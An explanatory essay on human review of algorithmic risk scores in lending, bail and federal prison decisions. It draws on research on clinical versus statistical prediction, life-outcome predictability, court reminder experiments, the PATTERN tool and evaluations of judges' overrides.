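# Human review of algorithmic decisions that predict future behaviour from past records

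## How past records become decisions, and what a reviewer can add

A risk score is a number or a level that estimates, from past records, how likely a future event is for a particular person. Judges consult these scores when they decide whom to hold before trial. Welfare offices use them to pick claims for investigation, police forces to decide which victims of violence need protection, and lenders to decide who gets credit. In many of these settings, a reviewer sees the score before it takes effect and can confirm or change the decision. An override occurs when the reviewer departs from the action that the system recommends.

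Governments rely heavily on human review of algorithmic decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for some human involvement in such decisions. He traces their appeal to an old tension in public offices. Officials must treat everyone alike, which calls for rules, but they must also respond to individuals, which calls for discretion. An algorithm with human review appears to offer both. But Green thinks the review mostly fails, because the great majority of the research he surveyed suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. It helps to establish what reviewers could add before asking how well they do the job, and that depends on what they can know that the score leaves out.

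### From the record to the decision

Irene, an invented applicant, asks a city fund to lend her the deposit on a rented flat. The fund has files on 10,000 earlier borrowers, with their ages, incomes, other debts and repayments. Its analysts first choose a target outcome, the recorded event that the system will predict. They settle on three missed instalments within a year, largely because the payments office already logs them. Then they look for the combination of entries in the old files that best distinguished borrowers who missed three instalments from those who did not, and turn it into a formula.

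The formula can be simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most instruments now in use appear to rely on older statistical methods. They could identify only one deployed tool, at the Pennsylvania parole board, that uses advanced machine learning.

Irene has a part-time income and two unpaid debts, and the formula gives her a score of 30 percent. This is above the fund's threshold of 25 percent, so the system attaches a recommendation to refuse. The file then goes to the reviewer, a caseworker, who telephones Irene and learns that both debts date from a five-month stay in hospital and that she has since recovered. Facts like these, which the reviewer can learn but the system does not use, are the context of the case. The caseworker then confirms or overrides the refusal.

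### What a score of 30 percent means

A score is calibrated if its percentages match the outcomes, so that about 30 of every 100 applicants who score 30 percent go on to miss three instalments. Nobody can tell from the score which applicants will be the 30, since the formula treats all 100 alike. Users of a score should check for calibration rather than assume it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of court instruments report it.

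The fund still has to do something with all 100. If it refuses them, it avoids 30 bad loans and turns away 70 people who would have repaid. Those 70 are false positives, people for whom the system wrongly predicts the outcome. If the fund lends to everybody, the 30 who miss their instalments are false negatives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter rather than an empirical one, and a little algebra bears them out. Let p be the risk, D the harm of a bad loan and W the harm of turning away a good borrower. Refusing does less harm than lending when

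p × D > (1 − p) × W.

The two sides balance at a risk of 25 percent if D is three times W. The fund's managers adopted that ratio when they picked 25 percent, though they may never have discussed it.

The caseworker makes the decisions more accurate only if she knows something that separates the 30 from the 70. Rereading the file will not help her tell them apart. The formula already counts Irene's part-time income, so a caseworker who marks her down for it again counts it twice. Suppose the caseworker approves 20 applicants whom the system recommended refusing, and that a bad loan counts as a loss of 3 and a good one as a gain of 1, as the fund's threshold implies.

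| The 20 applicants she approves | Bad loans | Good loans | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 30%, picked at random | 6 | 14 | −4 |
| Score of 30%, with a fact that lowers the risk to 15% | 3 | 17 | +8 |
| Score of 60%, with a fact that lowers the risk to 45% | 9 | 11 | −16 |
| Score of 60%, with a fact that lowers the risk to 10% | 2 | 18 | +12 |

An override helps only when a new fact lowers the applicant's risk below the fund's threshold. If a caseworker learns something true and relevant that lowers the risk from 60 to 45 percent, approving the loan still does harm by the fund's own standard, because 45 percent is well above the threshold. A modest fact is enough for Irene, who is five points above the threshold, but someone at 60 percent needs a very strong one.

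### Four ways in which records mislead

So far, a score of 30 percent has meant that the predicted outcome occurs in 30 out of 100 such cases. Problems with the records can make the score inaccurate in several ways, all of which could affect Irene's fund.

A proxy outcome is a recorded event that stands in for the one people care about, as arrest stands in for crime. A loan fund, for example, wants to know whether borrowers can repay, but it records missed instalments. A borrower whose wages always arrive two days after the due date will look like a bad risk in those records, even though they can repay.

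Outcomes are selective when an agency sees them only for people it treated in one way. A loan fund can see whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. Similarly, a court learns whether defendants would return for trial only if it releases them. A formula built from these records may predict poorly for people who were refused or detained.

Conditions also change, and a score that was accurate under earlier rules becomes outdated. If the fund starts to collect instalments directly from wages, missed payments will fall sharply, but the formula will keep predicting the old rate. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call this "temporal drift" in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, and warn that tests on data from a single period, including their own, can make a model look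 better than it would be in use.

In a feedback loop, decisions produce the records used to calculate later scores. Some applicants the fund refuses will borrow the deposit from an expensive lender and fall behind on repayments. When they apply again, their files show more debt and their scores go up, partly because the fund refused them.

### Errors that all cases share, and errors peculiar to one

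Suppose the new collection method halves the real risk, so that applicants who score 30 percent now default at a rate of 15 percent. Every score is then too high. The caseworker handling Irene's file cannot notice this from one loan, because a single repayment is likely at either rate. Experience helps only a little. Among 20 borrowers with a true risk of 30 percent, three or fewer will default by chance about one time in ten, so a caseworker who remembers three defaults in her last 20 such loans cannot conclude much. The fund, with a thousand such borrowers, would expect 300 defaults and see about 150, so it would easily find the error if it checked.

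The agency is therefore responsible for finding and correcting errors that all cases share. It can do this by counting outcomes and then refitting the formula, moving the threshold or withdrawing the score. Leaving these errors to reviewers also makes decisions inconsistent. Some caseworkers will have heard that the scores run high and will discount them, while others will not, so two applicants with the same file will get different answers depending on who reviews them.

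A reviewer can, however, find an error peculiar to one case in ten minutes by reading the file and making a phone call. One of Irene's debts may belong to another woman with the same name, or both may date from a hospital stay. The fund's statistics would hardly change if it got every such case wrong, because there are few of them and each is wrong in a different way.

The four ways in which records mislead can't be neatly divided into problems for the agency and problems for the reviewer. A caseworker can sometimes catch the effect of a proxy outcome, for example when she sees that the "missed" instalments were all two days late. She can do very little about selective outcomes, because she lacks the missing outcomes too. If she confirms a refusal, she never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

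### The objection from psychology

The main argument against letting people adjust scores is that people usually predict no better than formulas, and often worse. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, drew attention to the question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an appraisal of his work, credits him with showing, despite many objections, that the conflict between human judgement and formulas was a real problem, and with concluding early on that the available studies strongly favoured formulas.

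Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compare two ways of making predictions from facts about a person, such as test results, life history and interviewers' ratings. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, combines them. Across 136 studies of many kinds of prediction, Grove and Meehl found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. The clinician was more accurate in no more than 5 percent of those studies, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of reading notes on Meehl's book.

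*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reported the full meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. The pattern held regardless of the task, who the judges were and how much experience they had. The clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. This ought to worry anyone who designs a review, because an interview is where a reviewer would hope to pick up context.

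These results are easy to overstate. Those described as "equal or superior" include many ties. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) later pooled 67 studies of mental-health practitioners and found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods overall. The comparison is also between a person and a formula working separately, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's answer and decides whether to change it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist on treating these as separate questions. A score may be more accurate than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive it as advice, for instance because they ignore it.

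Their notation helps to show why formulas do so well. X stands for the recorded facts, U for the facts that only the human can observe, and ε for noise, which they define as salient but uninformative cues such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The machine's prediction is f(X) and the human's is g(X, U, ε). The human has more information, but U and ε arrive together in the same interview, often in the same sentence, with nothing to mark which is which. The formula has no access to U, but ε doesn't affect it either, and it gives the same weight to the same entry every time. This account makes the interview result less puzzling, since an interview supplies plenty of both U and ε.

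### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the standard exception. An equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema one evening, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should drop the equation and predict that the professor will stay at home.

The example is persuasive because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and broken legs are too rare for the equation's makers to have learned from many cases. A broken leg also almost always keeps someone from going to the cinema, so the observer doesn't have to weigh it carefully. In the table above, it is the fact that moves someone from 60 percent to 10.

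Most files contain no fact that justifies departing from the formula's prediction, but nearly all contain something that resembles one. Every life has details that no formula uses, such as a new partner, a sick parent, a sincere letter or a bad-tempered telephone call. Each suggests a reason why this person is different, and the reason is convincing because the reviewer sees this one case and not the 50 others in which an equally striking detail made no difference. Experts therefore find too many exceptions. Experience does not reliably correct the habit, because outcomes arrive a year later, if at all, and the agency never learns how the people it refused or detained would otherwise have behaved.

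The losses from overrides can be large even when some of the broken legs are real. Say that of 100 applicants with a risk score of 60 percent, five have a fact that lowers their risk to 10 percent, and another 20 have a vivid detail with no bearing on repayment. A caseworker who cannot tell these apart approves all 25. On the fund's scale, the five good overrides gain 3 points and the 20 bad ones lose 28, a net loss of 25 points that she would have avoided by overriding nobody.

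Whether real reviewers behave like this has to be tested with evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that, in the courts, override rates are high and evidence on when overrides help is limited.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A caseworker with 60 files to clear, each with a recommendation at the top, may simply agree with them all, including the one that lists another woman's debt. According to Green, oversight policies and guidance that refer to evidence at all usually include reservations, particularly about people relying too much on algorithmic advice. An office can easily have both automation bias and the broken-leg habit if its staff accept most recommendations with little checking and save their overrides for applicants with a moving story.

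### How predictable are lives?

Meehl's comparison shows which method tends to predict better, but not how well that method predicts. In 2017, a team led by sociologists at Princeton tested this with the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The challenge used data from a long-running study of thousands of American families, each with a child born in a large city around the year 2000. Researchers had interviewed or assessed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The organisers gave participants in the challenge the data up to age 9, which covered 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. For half of the families, they also provided six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, eviction,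 a layoff of the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training. Participants had to predict the same six outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back.

This arrangement makes a poor result hard to explain away, since no particular researcher or method can take the blame. The organisers received valid submissions from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning. They scored each by

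R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everybody scores 0.

The best submissions reached an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. If an event happens to 30 people in 100, the scores from a calibrated model with an R² of 0.05 typically differ from 30 percent by only about ten points, and they are rarely close to 0 or 100 percent.

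Complex models improved the predictions very little. A benchmark model with four variables, which an expert in the field had picked, did only slightly worse than the best submission and better than many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Although the teams used quite different techniques, Salganik and colleagues found that their predictions were much closer to one another than to the true outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as eviction, the errors were large for the families who experienced the event and small for the rest.

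Six outcomes from one survey are a narrow base, and later work has widened it. Cantrell and colleagues went back to the same families and predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A regression on a single variable came within 0.01 of the full procedure in the median case. What the models could predict was mostly what changes slowly, such as the child's height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63). (These figures come from half of the sample. The team is keeping the other half for a final check.)

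More records do not obviously solve the problem. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contest in the Netherlands, where 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One version of the task trained models on government register data for about four million people, and another used survey data for fewer than a thousand. The organisers scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people who had a child that the model correctly identified with the share of its predicted births that happened. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Part of that gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model still scored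 at least as high as the register model.

The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple regression on that answer alone scored 0.64, and only 38 percent of the survey submissions scored higher.

Results in other studies vary widely. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, a study of age at death, the best model had an R² of 0.013 and predicted that most people would die between the ages of 76 and 82. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, a study of people born in Britain in 1958, combined essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data to reach an R² of 0.38 for educational attainment. That is about double the best figure for school grades in the Challenge, but it leaves well over half of the variation unexplained.

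None of this transfers directly to the scores that agencies use. Cantrell and colleagues point out that they predicted six years ahead, while tools in social services often predict weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six instruments that courts use before trial. AUC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so random guessing would give 0.5. These instruments therefore predict better than chance, but many people with high scores never have the outcome.

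### Why the outcomes resisted prediction

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went and talked to the families. They chose 40, with extra weight on children whose grades were much higher or much lower than the best model had predicted, and held 114 interviews. They sort the error of any prediction into two parts:

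E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²].

The variance term is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error because no method can remove it while the records stay the same. They call the other term learning error, which is the distance between the prediction and the true average for people with that record. Adding cases reduces only learning error. Irreducible error falls when the records include more variables, but this can make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be more possible records than people who have ever lived.

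The interviews gave examples of the irreducible part. Bella had a settled childhood, but after the last data that the models could use, her father died, her mother became depressed, and her schoolwork got much worse. Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The best model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4. He reported 1.75, which covered only that term. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04). The interviewers learned that an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning and that her grandparents had taken the family in. No survey question had covered either. At age 9, Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, so she was grouped with children whose home lives were much less frightening than hers.

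These are explanations in hindsight, and the researchers are suitably careful about them. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades. Many children lose a parent and keep their grades up. If a story explains an outcome afterwards, that is only weak evidence that someone who knew the story beforehand would have predicted the outcome.

### Why low predictability does not favour the reviewer

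The models in the Challenge did badly, but the Challenge did not test whether people who know the case would do better. It compared models with one another and with a simple benchmark, and included no forecasts from teachers or social workers who knew the families. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers find out whether a complex model beats domain experts in their own setting. Lundberg and colleagues apply their account of error to all predictions, including those of human experts, and tell decision-makers to expect inaccuracy from both people and algorithms.

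The same decomposition, taken one step further, shows how much room a reviewer has. Write X again for the record and U for the context she can learn. The spread of outcomes among people with the same record splits exactly:

Var(Y | X) = Var(E[Y | X, U] | X) + E[Var(Y | X, U) | X].

A reviewer who learned all the context and weighed it perfectly could remove the variance of the averages, the first term after the equals sign, but not the rest. Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's mother belong to the first term, since somebody who visited when the girls were nine might have found out about them. The death of Bella's father and Charles's term in the basement belong to the second, because they had not happened at the time of the prediction.

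A reviewer may be able to remove only a small part of the uncertainty, even when the context she learns is striking. If the caseworker could ask the 100 applicants with a 30 percent risk a question that few real questions could match, it might divide them into 50 people with a risk of 10 percent and 50 with a risk of 50 percent. The variance in the whole group is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and her question would remove 0.04 of it, leaving about four-fifths of the uncertainty. The question would still be valuable, because it would move half of the group clearly below the fund's threshold. But this is the best case, in which she adds no noise of her own, and the research since Meehl gives little reason to expect that.

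In the Dutch birth study, asking people about their intentions predicted births better than millions of administrative records did, so contact with the person concerned is valuable, and a caseworker on the telephone has that contact. But the study used a plain regression to weigh the answers, so nobody had to judge how sincere the respondent sounded. An agency could likewise have its reviewers collect a few facts that the records lack, enter them in a fixed form, and let the formula combine them. Reviewers would then override the formula at their own discretion only for the rare fact that is as plain as a broken leg.

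When neither the formula nor the reviewer can do much to separate the 30 from the 70, Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to worry less about accuracy and more about whether their decisions lead to better outcomes. Irene's fund, for example, could offer smaller instalments to all 100 applicants instead of trying to predict who will miss three.

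## Court risk scores after the rules change

When a court changes how it treats defendants, it also changes how they behave, and a score computed from older records doesn't account for that. American courts are especially prone to this problem because many of them adopted scores and changed their rules at the same time. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) report that all fifty states altered their pretrial systems within about five years to jail fewer poor, low-risk defendants. Many places made a risk score central to the reform.

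Analysts fitted these scores to defendants under the old system, so the scores are too high after a reform that helps people return to court. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions". Some defendants will be recommended for detention even though the reform has made them safe to release.

Reforms do not always lower the risk that defendants will miss court. Money bail gives defendants a reason to return, because they lose the money if they don't. If a state abolishes it and puts nothing in its place, more defendants could miss court dates, and scores based on earlier records would then be too low. So the argument depends on how much a given reform changes behaviour, and in which direction.

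### Two experiments in New York

Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied people who receive a summons in New York City, typically for offences such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. Recipients must appear in court 60 to 90 days later. About 40 percent used to miss the date, and the court would then open a warrant for their arrest. The old summons form gave the court date at the bottom, below details about the police officer, and mentioned the warrant only on the back. The researchers worked with the city and the courts to move the date and place to the top and put the warning about the warrant in bold type on the front.

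The police did not hand out the new form at random, but the way they switched to it was nearly as useful. Each officer carried one pad of forms and changed over when it ran out or when a supervisor distributed new pads, mostly between May and July 2016. Fishbane and colleagues compared people who received an officer's last old forms with people who received the same officer's first new ones. This is a regression discontinuity design, which relies on people just before and just after a switch being otherwise alike. They did look alike in their earlier summonses, missed dates and offences. The new form reduced missed appearances by 6.2 percentage points from a starting rate of 47 percent, a relative fall of 13 percent. (The starting rate was high because people miss court most often at that time of year.)

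The second experiment was a randomised trial with 23,243 people who had received the new form and given the officer a mobile number. In the control group, which got no messages before the court date, 37.9 percent missed it. The others got texts seven days, three days and one day before the date, and their rate was 8 percentage points (21 percent) lower. Texts that only helped people plan the trip reduced missed appearances by 6 percentage points, texts that warned of a warrant by 8.9, and a mixture of the two by 9.9. These reductions were in addition to any effect of the new form.

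The researchers conclude that many people who miss court don't know the date or the consequences. In a laboratory experiment that supports this, 38 percent of people who saw the new summons form could recall the court date shortly afterward, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the old one.

These results do not apply directly to bail decisions, because the police do not usually arrest people who get a summons, and the courts do not usually detain them or ask for bail. Someone facing a serious charge may have stronger reasons to miss court, so a text message might have less effect. Still, a cheap change in procedure affected the outcome that many court scores predict, by enough to matter for scores near a threshold.

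### A score of 30 percent and a risk of 24

Daniel, an invented defendant, has a risk score that puts his chance of missing court at 30 percent. His court recommends detention at 25 percent or above. After the analysts fitted the score, the court began sending reminders to every defendant, which cut missed appearances by a fifth. Daniel's true risk is now 24 percent, so the recommendation to detain him is wrong by the court's own standard. His record has not changed, and a clerk who checked every entry would find no mistake.

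The court uses the same threshold as Irene's fund, so it counts a missed appearance as a harm of 3 and needless detention as a harm of 1. The harm per 100 defendants is as follows.

| Old score | True risk with reminders | Harm if the court releases all 100 | Harm if it detains all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 60 | 80 |
| 30% | 24% | 72 | 76 |
| 35% | 28% | 84 | 72 |

The error is small for people like Daniel and larger for those who scored just over 25 percent, whose true risk is only about 20 percent. If reminders cut everyone's risk by a fifth, the court could fix the problem without a new formula by moving the threshold on the old scale to 31.25 percent, which now corresponds to a true risk of 25 percent.

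The effect probably differs between defendants. In exploratory analyses, Fishbane and colleagues found that texts cut missed appearances by 27 percent among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 19 percent among everyone else. If those figures apply to two defendants who both score 32 percent, the one from a poor neighbourhood now has a risk of about 23 percent and the other about 26 percent, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold. No single threshold on the old scale can treat both correctly. The court would need to refit the formula and decide whether to use a defendant's neighbourhood at all.

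### PATTERN in the pandemic

A score can also go wrong because officials put it to a new use. The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk score for everyone in federal prison. The Justice Department released one, called PATTERN, in July 2019, and the Bureau of Prisons began using a revised version in late January 2020. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), PATTERN's developers designed it to predict rearrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release. They fitted it to data on people who left prison between fiscal years 2009 and 2013. Its four levels, from minimum to high, help determine who can earn credits towards earlier release.

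On 26 March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau to move more prisoners to home confinement because of the coronavirus. His memorandum, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), asked officials to consider all of each prisoner's circumstances, including age, health, conduct, crime and release plans. PATTERN was one factor, but anyone who scored above the minimum level would get no priority. The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020) pointed out that nobody had used PATTERN before. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr*, a coalition of advocacy groups objected that PATTERN was not meant for releasing people in a health emergency, and that the minimum-only rule would leave Black prisoners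 disproportionately exposed to the virus.

The objection about purpose is strong. PATTERN estimates what people do over three years after leaving custody, whereas the memorandum concerned people who would serve out their sentences at home under location monitoring. The pandemic also made keeping someone in prison more dangerous. Suppose officials still treat a new crime as three times as harmful as needless imprisonment. If the danger of infection adds a harm of 1 for every person they keep, the harms of release and imprisonment are equal when 3p = (1 − p) + 1, where p is the risk of a new crime. That puts the threshold at 50 percent instead of 25. The numbers are invented, but any added danger inside the prison raises the threshold, even when the score is perfectly accurate.

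Little is public about how officials chose the threshold. The memorandum gives no reason for stopping at the minimum level. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* revealed that the Bureau had changed what "minimum" meant without telling the public. In the 2019 report, a man counted as minimum risk on the scale for violent crime if he scored 21 or less. An unpublished draft policy lowered the limit to 6. Blayne Davis, serving a sentence for fraud in Louisiana, scored 7, and staff told him that he was in the low category. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told ProPublica, "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument." A Bureau spokesman said that the 2019 report had been an interim one and that the department had posted an update in January, but that update did not mention stricter categories.

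The drop from 21 to 6 probably exaggerates the change. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) explains that the revised PATTERN changed the points for individual items as well as the cut-offs. A 7 on the new scale is therefore not the same as a 7 on the old one, and Davis's score is not enough to determine whether he would have qualified under the 2019 version. The secrecy was a problem either way, because neither he nor his lawyers could check.

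The cut-offs also contained clear mistakes. On the men's scale for any crime, the published cut-off for minimum risk was a score below 11, but the developers' analysis had used a score below 9. Reviewers found that more than a fifth of the people in custody on 28 November 2020 had a risk level on file that differed from the one a computer calculated from their data.

By 21 May 2020 the Bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8 percent of those under its supervision. Roughly 20 percent had been rated minimum risk under the 2019 rules, though not all would have qualified for release. Two days earlier, after an outbreak killed prisoners at the Elkton prison in Ohio, a federal judge had ordered officials there to consider people at the low risk level as well, which changed the officials' rule for using the scores but not the scores themselves.

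### Can judges make the correction themselves?

A judge who knows about the reminders could discount Daniel's score and release him. But judges would have to guess how large the discount should be, and they would start from different beliefs. Fishbane and colleagues showed both summons forms to 145 criminal justice professionals, mostly prosecutors and defence lawyers. Only 69 percent thought that people with the new form would be more likely to come to court. If judges are similarly divided, some will not discount the score.

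Other judges will discount too much. A judge who believes that reminders halve the risk would treat Daniel as a 15 percent risk and release him, which happens to be the right decision. But the same judge would also release a defendant who scores 45 percent and whose true risk is 36 percent. Defendants with identical files would be released or jailed depending on the judge, whereas refitting the formula corrects every case at once.

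Judges can, however, find out whether the correction applies to a particular defendant. In New York, only about 11 percent of defendants gave a phone number. A programme that reaches 11 percent of people and cuts their missed appearances by 21 percent lowers the overall rate by little more than 2 percent. A judge who took a fifth off every score would wrongly discount the scores of nearly 90 percent of defendants. The judge can ask in a minute whether the court has a working number for the defendant, and the answer leaves little room for interpretation. The court's analysts should therefore set the size of the discount, and the judge or a clerk should establish who qualifies for it.

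### What retraining needs

Retraining needs outcomes from people who lived under the new rules and a record of which of them received reminders. Data on missed court dates can arrive within months, and a few hundred cases can be enough for a first check. Among 400 released defendants with scores near 30 percent, the old formula predicts 120 missed appearances, while a true risk of 24 percent would produce about 96. If the old formula were still accurate, a shortfall that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. Refitting the whole formula takes more data, especially if reminders help some groups more than others.

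The court sees outcomes only for the people it releases, so it also has to release some of those who score above 25 percent. Otherwise there will be no data for fitting the new formula in the range where the old one is wrong. Judges who override the score and release some of these defendants provide that data, whether or not their overrides are accurate on average.

Predictions of new crimes take far longer to update. PATTERN counts rearrests over three years, so the National Institute of Justice's third review had to rely on people who left prison in fiscal year 2018. Even corrections that required no new outcome data were slow. In the autumn of 2020, consultants found that the developers had measured age and eleven other items at the date of release, whereas staff score people during their sentences. Correcting this and other coding errors changed 37 of 60 weights and moved about a tenth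 of prisoners to a different risk level. The corrected version came into use in April 2022, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The consultants had still fitted their provisional version to the same people as before, those released between 2009 and 2013.

A score can validate well and still be out of date. In *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) found PATTERN highly predictive and described their work as its first external validation. But the article had appeared online in 2023, and Labrecque and Hester were the consultants the National Institute of Justice had hired to review the tool. The third official review reported AUC values of 0.76 to 0.78. AUC reflects only how a score ranks defendants, so it would barely change in Daniel's court, where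 reminders make every score a quarter too high but leave the ranking intact.

A court that wants to catch outdated scores has to compare predicted with actual rates, year by year and group by group. The December 2021 review of PATTERN made a similar comparison. On the men's scale for any crime, it found no significant overprediction for Black men, relative to white men with the same score, among those released in 2014 and 2015. Overprediction was 2 percent for the 2016 releases and 3 percent for 2017. The reviewers said only that this may suggest a trend over time. An overall AUC would not have revealed it.

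Federal law requires such a review of PATTERN every year. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, observes that criminal justice otherwise lacks general regulations on how officials assess risk, who reviews the tools and how judges should scrutinise them. The label "validated" is also of limited use because it has no standard definition, according to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers.

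While a court waits for new outcomes, it can publish one provisional correction for all its judges, with its supporting evidence and an expiry date. Each score should come with the years its records cover and a list of what has changed since. Judges can then confirm that the defendant will get the reminders, apply the correction, and record any further departure and the reason for it, so that analysts can later compare those cases with the outcomes. If the court has no phone number for Daniel, the judge can have a clerk take one before deciding whether to detain him.

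## What happens when judges overrule bail scores

Judges often overrule bail scores. In one large American city, they departed from the score's recommendation in 18 percent of cases between late 2016 and early 2020, and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention. A court cannot tell from its own records whether these overrides are wise, because it never sees how the people it detained would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to account for these missing outcomes and used it to compare the performance of the city's bail judges with that of the score.

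### Two obstacles to a fair comparison

A hypothetical judge, Ames, releases 80 percent of her defendants, and 16 percent of those released commit pretrial misconduct, which means they miss a court date or get arrested for a new offence before the case ends. A colleague who releases only 60 percent may have a lower misconduct rate simply because he is stricter, even if he is no better at telling who is risky.

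Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. For Ames, the score would release the 80 lowest-scoring defendants in every 100. The effect of judge j's overrides is

Δ(j) = M(j) − M(s, j),

where M(j) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released and M(s, j) is the rate if the court had released the same number strictly in order of score. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people, and who otherwise follows the ranking, has a Δ of zero. If Δ is positive, her overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

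The court knows Ames's own rate but not the score's, because she detained some of the 80 people she would have released by following the score. It could assume that they would have behaved like the people with similar scores whom she released. But she may have detained them for a reason that isn't reflected in the score, such as a threat to a witness. If her reasons were good, the detained people were riskier than their scores suggested, and the assumption makes the score look better than it is. Without any assumption, the range of possible results is too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues supposed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well and then that every one would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

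The same gap affects anyone who trains a formula on bail records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats the outcomes of detained defendants as indeterminate, and notes that identifying such cases requires knowledge of the field.

### Borrowing outcomes from other judges

The city's court sits day and night, and about 60 judges cover it on a rota. Once the researchers allow for the shift, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Over many cases, the judges therefore see much the same mix of people, so outcomes for defendants one judge released can help estimate how those another judge detained would have behaved if released.

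Three of Ames's colleagues also saw defendants from the lowest-scoring 80 in every 100, and released different shares of them.

| Judge | Share of these low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Brook | 70% | 11% |
| Chen | 80% | 12% |
| Diaz | 90% | 13% |
| A judge who released them all (extrapolated) | 100% | 14% |

Each ten-point increase in the release rate is associated with a one-point increase in the misconduct rate. If this trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would have a misconduct rate of 14 percent. The court would also have a 14 percent rate if it followed the score at Ames's release rate, so her 16 percent is two points worse. If the court had used only the outcomes it could observe, it would have estimated the score's rate at about 12 percent, and her error would have looked twice as large.

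The court can do the same for all defendants, whatever their scores. Suppose the line then reaches 15 percent. If the court released people by lottery, their misconduct rate would be 15 percent at any release rate, because they would be typical of all defendants. Ames also does worse than the lottery.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a series of cut-offs, with release rates from just under 70 percent to 100 percent, and joined the results into a curve. They then compared all 62 judges with the curve. Because a judge with a few hundred cases can look good or bad by luck, they estimated the share of judges above and below the curve after allowing for chance, rather than grade each judge.

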